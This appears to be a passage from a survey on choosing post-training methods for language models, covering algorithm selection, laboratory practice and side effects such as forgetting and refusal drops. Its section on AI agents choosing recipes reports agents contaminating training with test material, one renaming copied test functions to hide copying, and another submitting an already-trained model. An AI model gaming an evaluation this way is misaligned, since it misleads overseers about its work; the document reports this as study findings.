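Some optimization algorithms use only the order of the values they find. If one point has the value 3 and another has 5, changing the 5 to 500 does not affect them. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, used this fact to test whether prediction models rely on irrelevant information. They stretched the values of the test functions without changing their order and reran two such algorithms. The algorithms' results were identical, but 23 of the 59 features that describe the functions changed.

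Tanaka and colleagues trained a model on 2,400 versions of the 24 functions to predict how often one algorithm would beat the other. Its R² on the original test functions was 0.85, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. On the stretched functions, R² fell to 0.23, although the right answers were the same. A model trained on only the 36 unaffected features scored 0.45 on both sets. The first model also had those 36 features, but it relied on the others because they helped in training.

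The effect on selection was smaller. A selector choosing among six algorithms beat the single best solver (SBS) in 70% of comparisons on the original functions and 60% on the stretched ones, counting ties as half, where 50% is break-even. Some of the six algorithms are themselves affected by stretching, so shortcuts may not explain the whole drop.

A selection rule could use the average reward margin as a shortcut for choosing a preference training method. DPO, IPO and KTO train on the labels and never use a reward model's scores, so changing the reward model that measures the margins doesn't affect training. But Djuhera and colleagues found that it does change the margins, so a rule with a margin threshold might switch from DPO to KTO for a reason unrelated to either method.

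### Real problems and unseen functions

A selector can also fail because the new problems differ from those it was trained on. In *Evaluating Real-World Generalizability of Algorithm Selection Models*, Cenikj, Tuba and colleagues (2026) trained selectors on one of four collections of problems and tested them on all four. Two were synthetic benchmarks, one involved planning robot movements, and one planning drone routes. The baseline used whichever of eight algorithms performed best on average on the training collection.

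On the smallest problems, with six variables, most selectors did not improve on the baseline when applied to another collection. The main exception, a selector moved from a synthetic benchmark to the drone problems, gained up to 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Rescaling the data before computing features, a common way to remove irrelevant information, reduced that gain to between 0.1 and 0.4. Transfer worked more often on larger problems, but the gains were usually modest.

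Some selectors almost always picked the same algorithm, so they could do little more than match the baseline. One trained on the drone problems did so 96% of the time, and one trained on a synthetic benchmark did so 90% of the time. When Cenikj and colleagues merged the four collections, every selector beat the baseline. But the training and test problems then came from the same four collections, so this is only weak evidence of how the selectors would perform on a fifth.

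Tanaka and colleagues also tested their models on functions left out of training. R² was negative in all 36 variants, which means that predicting the average would have been more accurate. The measurements a selection rule uses can also fail on new problems. *Algorithm Selection with Zero Domain Knowledge via Text Embeddings* (2026) cites a report that SATzilla's original program for computing features failed on more than a fifth of modern competition problems.

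### Specialists outside their training class

The members of a portfolio may also generalize poorly, especially if an automated search designed them for one kind of problem. Sim, Renau and Hart (2025), in *Beyond the Hype*, tested heuristics (quick rules that give good but not always optimal solutions) for online bin packing, where a program must put each item into a bin as it arrives and use as few bins as possible. Best Fit, a hand-designed rule, puts each item in the fullest bin that still has room for it.

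Sim and colleagues compared five heuristics written by language models with five hand-designed ones on 6,064 bin-packing problems from 12 datasets. One of the model-written heuristics, FSW, came from a search on problems whose item sizes follow a Weibull distribution. On problems of that kind with 10,000 items, FSW used 0.37% more bins than the theoretical minimum, while the hand-designed Best Fit used 4.00% more. Across the 12 datasets, FSW used an average of 113.21% more bins than the minimum, compared with 5.85% for Best Fit. Best Fit was best or tied for best on ten of the 12 datasets.

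Knowing the type of data would not have been enough to choose the best heuristic. One of the 12 datasets had Weibull sizes, like the data FSW was designed on, but with different parameters. On that dataset, FSW was the worst of the ten heuristics and another heuristic designed on Weibull data was the best. Retuning the numbers inside the heuristics changed their overall results by at most 2.5%, so the weakness seems to be in the form of the rules.

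Some designed heuristics work well beyond the problems they were designed on. FS1, whose designers used a different class of problems, halved Best Fit's excess on the largest problems of that class and came second across the benchmark. *A2DEPT* (2026) describes complete delivery-routing solvers, each designed by a language model on one of three customer layouts. On the other two layouts, each solver's gap from the best solutions was at most about 1.5 times its gap on its own layout. The solver designed on randomly scattered customers had the best average over the three. Alfano and colleagues' evolved objectives also had mixed results, transferring well between ant datasets but poorly to language models.

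### Designing specialists as a set

Gungordu, Xiong and Fekri (2026), in *MOSAIC*, try to overcome the narrowness of specialist heuristics by designing many of them together. MOSAIC divides the space of problem features into cells and keeps one specialist and up to three sample problems in each.

1. Pick two heuristics that do well in distant parts of the space.
2. Have a language model write a program that creates problems on which one beats the other.
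3. Fit a decision tree to find which features predict the winner, and add the new problems to their cells.
4. Have language models explain the difference and write new heuristics, which replace a cell's specialist if they do better there.

Finally, the system builds a small portfolio, adding one heuristic at a time and always choosing the one that most improves the best result on each problem. Gungordu and colleagues ran the search on tours of 50 cities and tested it on tours of up to 200 cities in several layouts. On 200 cities, with one of the language models they tried, a portfolio of three heuristics produced tours 12.18% longer than optimal, compared with 15.21% for the best rival system. In separate tests with a different language model, tours averaged 9.57% longer than optimal when the sample problems evolved during the search and 10.24% when they were kept fixed.

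The program runs every heuristic in the portfolio on each problem and keeps the shortest tour, which is easy when the heuristics are fast and tour lengths are easy to compare. These results therefore don't test a selector, which would have to choose a heuristic in advance, a choice that gets harder as the pool grows. Going from five heuristics to the full pool reduced the excess tour length on 200 cities from 10.96% to 8.81%, but that assumes a perfect choice for each problem.

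### Giving the selector less freedom

Keeping the portfolio small could reduce these problems. A selection rule has less room for error when choosing between two or three methods that have clearly different strengths than among twenty variants of DPO, and a smaller portfolio gives up little potential improvement if many of the variants are redundant.

Coarse rules also help. *Unsupervised Multi-kernel Learning for Automated Algorithm Selection* (2026) groups problems by their features, without using any solver's results, then gives each group the solver with the best average on that group's training problems. Even this may need more datasets than exist for preference training. Suppose a developer sorts 20 datasets into four groups of five, and KTO's lead over DPO varies within each group with a standard deviation of three points. The average lead in a group then has a standard error of 1.3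 points, about as large as the likely gain. But a rule that follows from the format of the data, such as using KTO for unpaired ratings, doesn't have to be learned from earlier datasets.

Finer rules may add little to coarse ones. In *LLM-Driven Instance-Specific Heuristic Generation and Selection*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had a language model design heuristics for 3,150 subclasses of bin packing and tested them on 1,350 others. A single general heuristic used 10.84% more bins than the theoretical minimum. Using the heuristic from the most similar subclass reduced this excess to 4.88%, having a language model choose among similar subclasses gave 4.78%, and a random pick gave 4.95%. Specialization therefore helped a lot here, but the final selection step hardly mattered. The subclasses were split at random, so most test subclasses probably closely resembled some of the training ones.

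Designers can also restrict the selector to features that the methods respond to. When Tanaka and colleagues computed features from only the order of the values, R² was 0.66 on both the original and the stretched functions. The ordinary features scored 0.85 on the original functions but 0.24 on the stretched ones, so the standard test on the original functions would not have shown the advantage of using order alone. Adding stretched copies of the training functions raised the ordinary features' score on stretched functions to 0.58. A designer of a preference selector could similarly score each training dataset with several reward models, which would need no new training runs for methods that use only the labels.

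Finally, the selector can use the SBS unless the new dataset resembles its training datasets and the predicted advantage is clearly larger than the usual error. This limits the harm from bad choices. If a selector departs from the SBS on one dataset in ten and loses 18 points each time, as IPO did on the wrong dataset in Spangher and colleagues' results, its average falls by only 1.8 points. But it also limits the possible gain, since a two-point improvement on one dataset in ten raises the average by only 0.2 points.

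### A fair test for preference methods

A test of a preference selector should hold out whole families of datasets. Two datasets belong to the same family if they share prompts, responses or judges. UltraFeedback, its cleaned versions and its copies with flipped labels form one family. A mixture such as UltraMix belongs in the same family as every dataset that contributed to it.

1. Hold back one family. Use only the others to choose the features, the portfolio, the selector's settings and the SBS.
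2. Let the selector choose a method for each held-back dataset before anyone trains a model on it.
3. Train models on those datasets with every method in the portfolio, using equal tuning effort and several seeds.
4. Compare the selector's choices with the SBS, and also with a selector that has deliberately uninformative features. If the second selector does equally well, the measurements are not responsible for the gain.
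5. Repeat this for every family, and average the results by family so that one with many copies doesn't dominate.
6. Make changes that should not matter, such as reordering the pairs or measuring margins with another reward model, and count how often the selector's choice changes.

If developers plan to use the selector with new base models, they should hold back families of base models in the same way. They should also report how often the selector chooses a method other than the SBS, because a selector that almost always chooses the SBS can match its performance without having learned anything useful.

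The number of families limits how much such a test can show. A selector with an even chance of beating the SBS on each family would win on every family one time in 32 if there were five families, and one time in 256 if there were eight. A hundred datasets from five families are therefore much weaker evidence than a hundred independent datasets would be.

Raheja and Pochhi's table is a hand-written rule that needs no training runs, but its advice comes partly from published results on popular public datasets. A fair test of the table would therefore need datasets that played no part in the studies behind it.

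## How laboratories choose training methods in practice

Developers have to pick a training method for every model they release, whether or not they have a tested rule for choosing one, and some have published detailed accounts of how they chose. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* covers SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model from 2025, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) covers two much larger models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) documents Amazon's training of a public base model with 106 billion parameters.

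All four developers began with SFT and then took different routes.

| Model | Tasks with checkable answers | Open-ended quality | How the skills come together |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | APO-zero on preference pairs | APO-zero on preference pairs | One preference stage |
| Olmo 3 Think | DPO, then RL with answer checkers | DPO, then RL with an AI judge | One preference stage and one RL stage |
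| DeepSeek-V4 | RL with rule-based checkers | RL with an AI judge and grading criteria | One specialist per domain, then distillation |
| Rufus-Air | RL with answer checkers and program tests | RL with a reward model | Seven RL stages, one after another |

All three developers that trained with reinforcement learning (RL) used group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. These methods compare each answer's reward with the average reward for a group of answers to the same prompt.

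### Choosing by the kind of feedback

In Olmo 3's RL stage, the algorithm is the same for every domain but the source of the reward changes. A program compares each maths answer with a reference answer, test cases check code, and small functions check constraints such as word limits. No program can judge open-ended chat, so a language model scores it from 0 to 1. DeepSeek divides its tasks in the same way, and where answers are hard to check, the model being trained also grades them against written criteria.

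Chang and colleagues ordered their training stages by how reliable the reward was, because they were worried about reward hacking, in which a model learns to raise its reward without doing the task better. Reasoning and coding came first because their checkers are hard to fool, and RLHF came last so that the model would spend less time training against an exploitable reward. Instruction following came early even though it used an AI judge. The model already followed instructions fairly well, which left little room to exploit the judge, and they saw no serious hacking in that stage.

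For open-ended quality, they chose RL against a reward model over DPO so that the model would get feedback on its own new responses rather than on a fixed set. This resembles the earlier argument about coverage, but they present it as a design decision, not as the result of comparing it with DPO.

Safety training fits this pattern less well. Olmo 3's developers used about 86,000 safety examples in SFT for the 32-billion-parameter model and about 12,000 safety prompts in its preference data. Their RL data had no safety category, yet the model's safety score rose from 65.3 after DPO to 68.8 after 750 RL steps and 83.6 after 2,300. Amazon's team left harmlessness to the final RLHF stage, because no earlier stage explicitly checked responses for harmful content. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training one expert model on safety, helpfulness and conversation, and another on reasoning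 and tool use.

### What developers measure

Developers measure their data mostly to decide which examples to use. The most common measurement is how often the current model solves a prompt. If all eight answers in a GRPO group are correct, or all eight are wrong, each reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the prompt. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, the developers removed prompts that it solved more than five times in eight. In reasoning RL, Chang and colleagues removed prompts that their model solved more than 80% of the time or never solved. They concluded that the gains in this stage depended more on this kind of filtering than on the details of the RL algorithm.

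Amazon's team also scored the responses in three public preference datasets with a reward model, much as a selector would, before choosing prompts for RLHF. The average gap between preferred and rejected responses was 6.7 points in HelpSteer3, 5.0 in Arena Human Preference and 4.2 in Anthropic HH. Under a rule favouring large gaps, the team would have picked HelpSteer3. But in trial runs, the reward model couldn't score HelpSteer3's prompts consistently, and the trained model got worse at science and instruction following. The team chose Anthropic HH, which had the smallest gap.

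They used only the prompts from Anthropic HH and scored the new responses with the reward model, so the dataset's labels, many of which researchers suspect are wrong, had no direct effect on training. A developer who trains this way has to worry about errors in the reward model instead, and a noise rate measured on the original labels is of little use for estimating those errors.

Length bias comes closer to a measured property that could guide the choice of loss. In an appendix, *SimPO* (2024) reports that adding length normalisation to DPO helped significantly in only one of the settings tested, where the preference data had a strong length bias. A developer could measure that bias in minutes, but SimPO's designers noticed the connection after training the models, and one setting is weak evidence for a rule.

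### Comparing losses before choosing

Some developers tried several preference losses and kept the one that scored best. *Tulu 3* (2024), from the same institute as Olmo 3, compared DPO, SimPO and length-normalised DPO. Only the length-normalised version improved on the starting model overall, so the team tuned it further and used it for the final models.

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) compared DPO and SimPO on the same preference pairs and the same 8-billion-parameter model, searching over four learning rates and four pairs of values for SimPO's other settings. SimPO raised the average score by 5.2 points over SFT, about one point less than DPO did. Adding a preference stage with either loss therefore improved the score at least five times as much as choosing DPO over SimPO.

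Hugging Face could switch between training losses by changing one line of code. It tested several on instruction-following data, and APO-zero, a variant of anchored preference optimization, raised the score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, by 15 to 20 points over supervised fine-tuning (SFT). APO-zero also did best overall on other kinds of task, so Hugging Face used it from then on. The reported gain is over SFT, not over the other losses, so it doesn't show how much Hugging Face gained by comparing losses.

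Hugging Face and the Allen Institute built the preference data for SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 Think in almost the same way. For each prompt, Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. Hugging Face chose APO-zero for SmolLM3, and the Allen Institute chose DPO for Olmo 3 Think.

Both choices fit the rule that APO-zero suits data whose preferred responses are better than the model's own. Qwen3-32B was far stronger than the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3. The Olmo 3 model had already learned most of what it could from imitation, and more SFT on Qwen3-32B's responses made it worse. But Hugging Face based its decision on test scores, not this rule.

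The Allen Institute added a preference stage because further SFT had failed. Its researchers reasoned that the model could still learn from the contrast between a good response and a much worse one, even when it could not learn from copying the good response. This is the clearest example in these four cases of choosing a method based on how the data relate to the model. However, the researchers were choosing between imitation and comparison, not between different preference losses. After choosing DPO, they tuned the mix of prompts, the learning rate and the number of pairs.

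Olmo 3's developers also used one loss for data from different sources. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the DPO stage of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model included 125,000 pairs from a strong and a weak model and 125,000 pairs that a GPT model had judged. A model trained only on the first kind agreed sycophantically with users more often than one trained only on the second.

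### Training specialists and merging them

By 2026 many developers had begun to train a separate copy of a model for each domain and then combine the copies. DeepSeek gives each specialist SFT and then GRPO, with prompts and rewards from its own domain. More than ten specialists then act as teachers for a single student model through on-policy distillation. The student writes a response, a specialist supplies its own probabilities for each next token, and training brings the student's probabilities closer to them. DeepSeek writes the loss as

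w₁ · KL(student, specialist 1) + w₂ · KL(student, specialist 2) + …

where the weights w reflect the importance of each specialist. This is the KL penalty from RLHF with a specialist in place of the reference model and no reward to balance it. If the student is split evenly between two possible next tokens and the maths specialist favours the first by 90% to 10%, the KL divergence at that point is 0.51. It falls to zero when the student's probabilities match the specialist's.

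The student could instead learn by SFT on text that the specialists wrote. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes merging twelve specialists, rejects this approach because the student would never learn how to continue after its own mistakes. In on-policy distillation, the specialist corrects text that the student wrote.

*MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) explains why developers separate the domains. If one model learns maths, coding and other subjects by RL at the same time, the updates for one subject may work against those for another. If it learns them in turn, the result may depend on the order. Separate specialists avoid both problems during RL, although the student must still reconcile what the specialists teach.

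The approach has spread quickly. *Motif 3* (2026) describes seven specialists, six of them trained with GRPO, and *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) finds similar designs in MiMo-V2-Flash, Nemotron-Cascade 2 and KAT-Coder-V2. Controlled evidence that it beats a single pipeline is scarcer. DeepSeek says that distillation avoids the performance loss that often comes with mixed RL or with averaging the specialists' weights. Chang and colleagues trained their stages in sequence and did not try the alternative.

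These specialists differ by domain, not by data regime. A maths specialist and a coding specialist are usually trained with the same algorithm on different prompts and rewards. Specializing by data regime would mean using DPO on a clean set of coding preferences and KTO on a noisy one, whereas a domain-based system sends both sets to the coding specialist.

The selection step is also much simpler than in SATzilla. In MNN-Pocket, every training example has the domain label of its source dataset, and this label determines which of four specialists teaches it. The developers don't have to estimate anything or learn a rule from past datasets, so there is little risk of overfitting a selector. For the same reason, the success of these systems is not evidence that measured properties such as label noise can predict the best preference loss.

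Training paths sometimes differ between specialists. In *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026), five specialists for images and text started from the same model. Three had SFT and RL only in their own domain. The other two, for reading text in images and for operating computer interfaces, had SFT across several domains before specialized RL. Each specialist was best in its own domain and behind the others elsewhere, but the two with broader SFT were the strongest overall, which suggests that broad training before specialization helps.

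### What one pipeline saves

The most obvious drawback of adding training methods is the extra trial runs. RL experiments took so much time and computing power that Olmo 3's developers could not test every combination of dataset and algorithm. They tested algorithm changes mainly on maths, then applied the result to all four domains. They also developed the data mixture on the 7-billion-parameter model and reused it for the 32-billion-parameter one. A single RL run on the smaller model took about 15 days, or six after they improved their software. Evaluation took 10–20% of the computing budget while they were developing the recipe.

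Tuning multiplies the number of training runs. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that an earlier Olmo model needed much higher learning rates than those in the Llama 3.1 recipe its developers had started from. They searched again for a larger version, trying five learning rates for SFT and five for DPO. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* searched 16 combinations of settings for SimPO. An equally thorough search for each of five losses would take 80 runs for one dataset and one base model.

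The effects of one stage can also disappear in the next, as the scores of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model show.

| Test | SFT | DPO | RL, 750 steps | RL, 2,300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| IFEval (instruction following) | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

DPO raised the chat score by 9.5 points and lowered the instruction-following score by 3.3 points. RL then removed the whole chat gain and more than reversed the drop in instruction following. Someone choosing a preference loss from the scores right after DPO would have been judging it on changes that didn't last. Testing each loss properly would have meant repeating the RL stage for each one. The interaction also varies with the model, since RL raised the chat score of the 7-billion-parameter version by another 1.5 points.

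Extra methods need software and people to maintain them. Amazon's coding-agent stage runs a test suite inside an isolated virtual machine for every attempt. Its service can handle about 10,000 of these machines at once and costs around $10,000 a month to maintain, not counting the processors used for training. SmolLM3 had no RL stage, mostly because the team ran out of time and already had a model that compared well with others of its size.

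Specialist teachers can also take up too much memory to load onto the accelerators together. Solar Open 2 has twelve, each with 250 billion parameters, so its developers keep one on the accelerators and swap in the others from ordinary memory as needed.

Other pressures favour separate methods. A developer can't use a maths checker to improve a poem, so a general-purpose assistant needs at least two kinds of reward. A reward model can also make results worse on tasks it isn't equipped to judge, as Amazon's trials with HelpSteer3 showed. Separate specialist models let teams work in parallel, and *Beam Model Technical Report* lists being able to train and evaluate each expert independently as an advantage.

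Merging specialists is getting easier too. *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) combines specialists that share a base model by solving a least-squares problem for each layer. This only requires running the specialists on a few hundred of their own answers, and adding another specialist requires no retraining. If the method works for large models, the difficulty of merging will be a weaker argument for a single pipeline, although each specialist will still need its own training.

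### What closed laboratories disclose

All of these accounts come from developers who release their models' weights, and even they often omit important details. Chang and colleagues complain that post-training reports tend to leave out what another team would need to repeat the work and instead read like system cards, the documents companies publish about a model's abilities and safety tests.

Companies that sell access to closed models generally disclose less. In their system cards, they may name a broad technique such as RLHF but omit the loss, settings, data and alternatives they tried. A closed laboratory could therefore be choosing losses by measured label noise without outsiders knowing. The evidence that laboratories choose methods by the kind of feedback is strong only for open developers.

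### When AI agents choose the recipe

Developers have also begun to test whether AI agents, language models that can write and run code on their own, can make these decisions. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave each agent a small base model, a target test and ten hours on one processor. The agent could use any data and any method, but it could not train on the test questions or submit a different model. The study used four base models and seven tests, which covered maths, science, coding, the use of software functions, creative writing and health advice.

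The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, reached a weighted average of 23.2%. The base models scored 7.5%, and the versions their developers had trained for general use scored 51.1%. Agents did better on narrow tasks. One trained a Gemma model to score 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's own version, which also had to be good at many other things.

All the agents relied mainly on SFT and spent their time adjusting data and settings, sometimes through as many as ten versions of a training script. None used PPO or KTO. Only Claude models used GRPO, always after SFT. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used it in 33% of its tasks, all with checkable answers, and made the only attempt at DPO, for creative writing. The few uses of methods other than SFT therefore matched the kind of feedback available for the task.

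Relying on SFT may have been sensible under the circumstances. Rank and colleagues note that base models often fail because they answer in the wrong format, which SFT can fix quickly, and ten hours leave little time for RL. Sonnet 4.6 used the most RL but scored only 16.4%, though it differs from Opus 4.6 in many other ways.

*TrainExplorer* (2026) tries to make agents consider more options. It gives them a library of more than 300 papers from which to list possible strategies, then has them change one part of the training process at a time to see which changes help. With the language model GLM-5.2, it scored 39.0% on PostTrainBench, compared with 31.7% for the same model in Claude Code, a general programming tool. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 36.2% in OpenAI's equivalent tool. These tests don't include the strongest models available by December 2026.

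TrainExplorer switched strategies 37.5% of the time, compared with 9.5% for Claude Code. In a smaller test on one base model, removing the planning step lowered the score from 37.8% to 32.5%, and allowing several changes at once lowered it to 34.2%. Considering more strategies seems to help. But the strategies include selecting, cleaning and generating data as well as SFT and RL, so these results don't show how much of the gain came from choosing a better training method.

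Agents also broke the rules to raise their scores. An AI judge that Rank and colleagues used to inspect the code and data flagged 12 of 84 Opus 4.6 runs for contamination with test material. In one case, the agent had copied coding problems from the test and renamed the functions, which made the copying harder to spot. Kimi K2.5 repeatedly failed to train a working model and submitted one that the base model's developer had already trained. Anyone who lets an agent choose the recipe therefore has to inspect the data and code behind the model as well as its score.

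## How the choice of method affects predictable behaviour

Two training methods with the same benchmark win rate can still differ in which earlier skills they weaken, how varied the outputs are, and how often the model refuses a dangerous request. Researchers look for these differences by varying the method while holding the data fixed. They can rarely do this exactly because, as *Fixing It in Post* (2025) points out, each algorithm needs its data in a particular form. For example, *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trains models with SFT, DPO and GRPO on the same mixture of two groups' answers, but DPO receives pairs built from each group's majority answer, while GRPO compares eight attempts by the model with one sampled answer.

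### When the preferred response becomes less likely

DPO can lower its loss while making the preferred response less likely, as in the frog stories. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*, and examine which responses become more likely instead. They trained models with DPO on a single prompt with a one-word answer. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, while other spellings of "yes" became more likely. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most.

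This happens because a model represents each word as a vector, and a DPO step raises a word's log-probability according to how well its vector aligns with the preferred word's vector minus the rejected word's. In an invented example, the vectors have one dimension, negation, with "Never" at 2, "No" at 1 and "Yes" at −1. If "No" is preferred to "Never", preferred minus rejected is 1 − 2 = −1, so the step changes the log-probabilities of "Never" by −2, "No" by −1 and "Yes" by +1, apart from an amount common to all words. The step therefore raises "No" relative to "Never", as the label required, but it also raises "Yes" relative to both.

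The same thing can happen with whole responses. Razin and colleagues had two chat models write two responses to each of a set of unsafe prompts, and labelled refusals as better than compliance. The models already refused often, so in more than 70% of pairs both responses were refusals, and a reward model picked the better one. The training was meant to teach refusal, but DPO cut Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%.

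Razin and colleagues could predict which pairs would cause displacement by comparing the model's internal representations of the two responses. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the least similar responses prevented the drop in refusals. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented it, but filtering raised the refusal rate more. Switching from DPO to IPO would probably not have helped, since IPO caused similar displacement in the one-word experiments.

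Displacement also affects text outside the training pairs. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that DPO sharply lowered the likelihood of both preferred and rejected responses in a test set.

Two losses can score the same but differ in displacement. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) compared DPO with their own loss, SquaredPO, on the same Reddit summaries and Llama model. SquaredPO divides each response's β by the ratio of the response's current probability to its reference probability. If training halves a response's probability, its β doubles, which counteracts a further fall.

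DPO and SquaredPO performed almost the same after one epoch, with length-controlled win rates of 29.6% and 29.2% on AlpacaEval 2 and scores of 7.925 and 7.924 on MT-Bench. With more training, their win rates against the starting model diverged.

| Epochs | DPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

Of the preferred responses that became less likely in DPO's first epoch, 99.63% became even less likely in each of the next three, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO. A developer who compared only benchmark scores after one epoch would have missed the difference between the methods, although the preferred responses' probabilities had already fallen further under DPO. But Pipano and colleagues used a weak penalty, β = 0.01, and a larger β might have prevented DPO's collapse. Stopping after one epoch would also have avoided it.

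### Forgetting under SFT and online RL

Training on a new task can damage a model's existing skills. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, science questions and tool use, using either SFT or GRPO. They used the same prompts for both methods and trained dozens of models with different settings. At equal accuracy on the new task, the GRPO models kept nearly all their earlier scores on unrelated benchmarks, while the SFT models lost much more.

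Their explanation is that online reinforcement learning starts from answers the model already gives. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in style A 40% of the time, correctly in style B 10% of the time, and wrongly otherwise. Rewarding every correct answer tends to preserve the 4-to-1 ratio, so the model ends at 80% A and 20% B. SFT on demonstrations that all use style B moves the original model to 100% B. Both trained models answer correctly every time, but the KL divergence from the original model is log 2 = 0.69 after reinforcement learning and log 10 = 2.30 after SFT.

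Shenfeld and colleagues found that the KL divergence between the original and trained models on the new task predicted forgetting, with an R² of 0.96 in small image classifiers and 0.71 in language models. They averaged the divergence over the original model's responses. When they designed SFT labels for the image task to minimise this divergence, SFT caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

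*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) measured the trade-off on larger models, using SFT data from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The table shows, in percentage points, the gain on the training task and the average loss on other tasks, including two safety tests; a negative loss is an improvement.

| Model and training task | SFT gain | SFT loss elsewhere | GRPO gain | GRPO loss elsewhere |
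|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, arithmetic | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, arithmetic | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

A selector that scored methods only on the training task would choose SFT for instruction following with both models. With Llama, that choice would gain 6.8 points on the task and lose 24.4 more points elsewhere.

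Both teams conclude that using on-policy data affects forgetting more than the form of the loss does. Shenfeld and colleagues found that SimPO, trained on fixed responses, caused about as much forgetting as SFT, while a simple online method without negative examples gave results similar to GRPO's. Chen and colleagues greatly reduced forgetting under SFT by having the current model write new training responses at the start of each epoch. This suggests that switching between offline losses such as DPO and SimPO would affect forgetting less than switching to online training, though SimPO was the only offline preference loss in these tests.

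Neither KL divergence nor the choice between SFT and RL fully predicts forgetting. Chen and colleagues found that the relationship between KL and forgetting did not always hold in their experiments, and *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that KL alone is not a complete predictor. The source of the demonstrations also affects forgetting. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), SFT on answers from a large Qwen model caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in a smaller Qwen model. The smaller Qwen model beat the RL-trained models on GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions outside its training data.

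### New subjects, variety and refusals

In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to summarize Reddit posts, then tested it on both Reddit posts and news articles. The table gives the percentage of summaries that an AI judge preferred to a human-written one. Every preference method started from the same SFT stage.

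| Method | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 89.9 | 58.1 |
| KTO | 81.1 | 51.1 |
| GRPO | 62.6 | 58.8 |
| ORPO | 61.0 | 35.3 |
| SFT only | 59.6 | 36.1 |
| PPO | 44.3 | 59.7 |

PPO was worst on Reddit and narrowly best on news. Karouzos and colleagues describe DPO as overspecialized because its win rate fell by 32 points from Reddit to news, but on news it was still within two points of PPO. A developer who chose DPO from the Reddit results would therefore have lost little performance on news, but would have been wrong to expect a win rate near 90% there.

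Preference training also made the summaries more alike. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 prompts and scored how much they differed in meaning, with zero for no difference. The score was 0.46 after SFT, 0.32 after ORPO and 0.24 after DPO. A user would notice this when asking for several ideas, but might not when reading a single summary.

In a separate safety experiment, the side effects depended on the base model. SFT on a larger model's responses gave OLMo-3-7B a safety score of 95.6% on requests about violence. Adding DPO lowered the score to 63.1%, while KTO and ORPO kept it above 95%. With Llama-3.1-8B, scores stayed above 95% for all three methods, so tests on Llama alone would have missed the drop in OLMo's safety.

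### Underspecification

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) gives a general explanation of such surprises. A training pipeline is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Some of these models may behave very differently on other data, which the usual test does not reveal. Arbitrary details such as the random seed then determine which model the developer gets. D'Amour and colleagues found underspecification in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

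Retraining will probably reproduce a fault caused by bias in the data. For example, if doctors draw ink marks around suspicious skin lesions, using the ink will help any classifier score well on their photographs. In an underspecified pipeline, however, a model may learn a harmful shortcut in one training run but not in the next.

Preference data often leave much of a model's behaviour unspecified, such as the probability of the unjudged response in the earlier example with three possible responses. This unspecified behaviour depends on the starting model, the method and the details of training, so changing the method can change it.

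A model's behaviour can vary between training runs even when the method stays the same. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model five times with the same data and settings, changing only the random seed. The model's score on a test of harmful compliance ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. If two methods are compared with one run each, a difference of 0.09 could therefore be due to chance.

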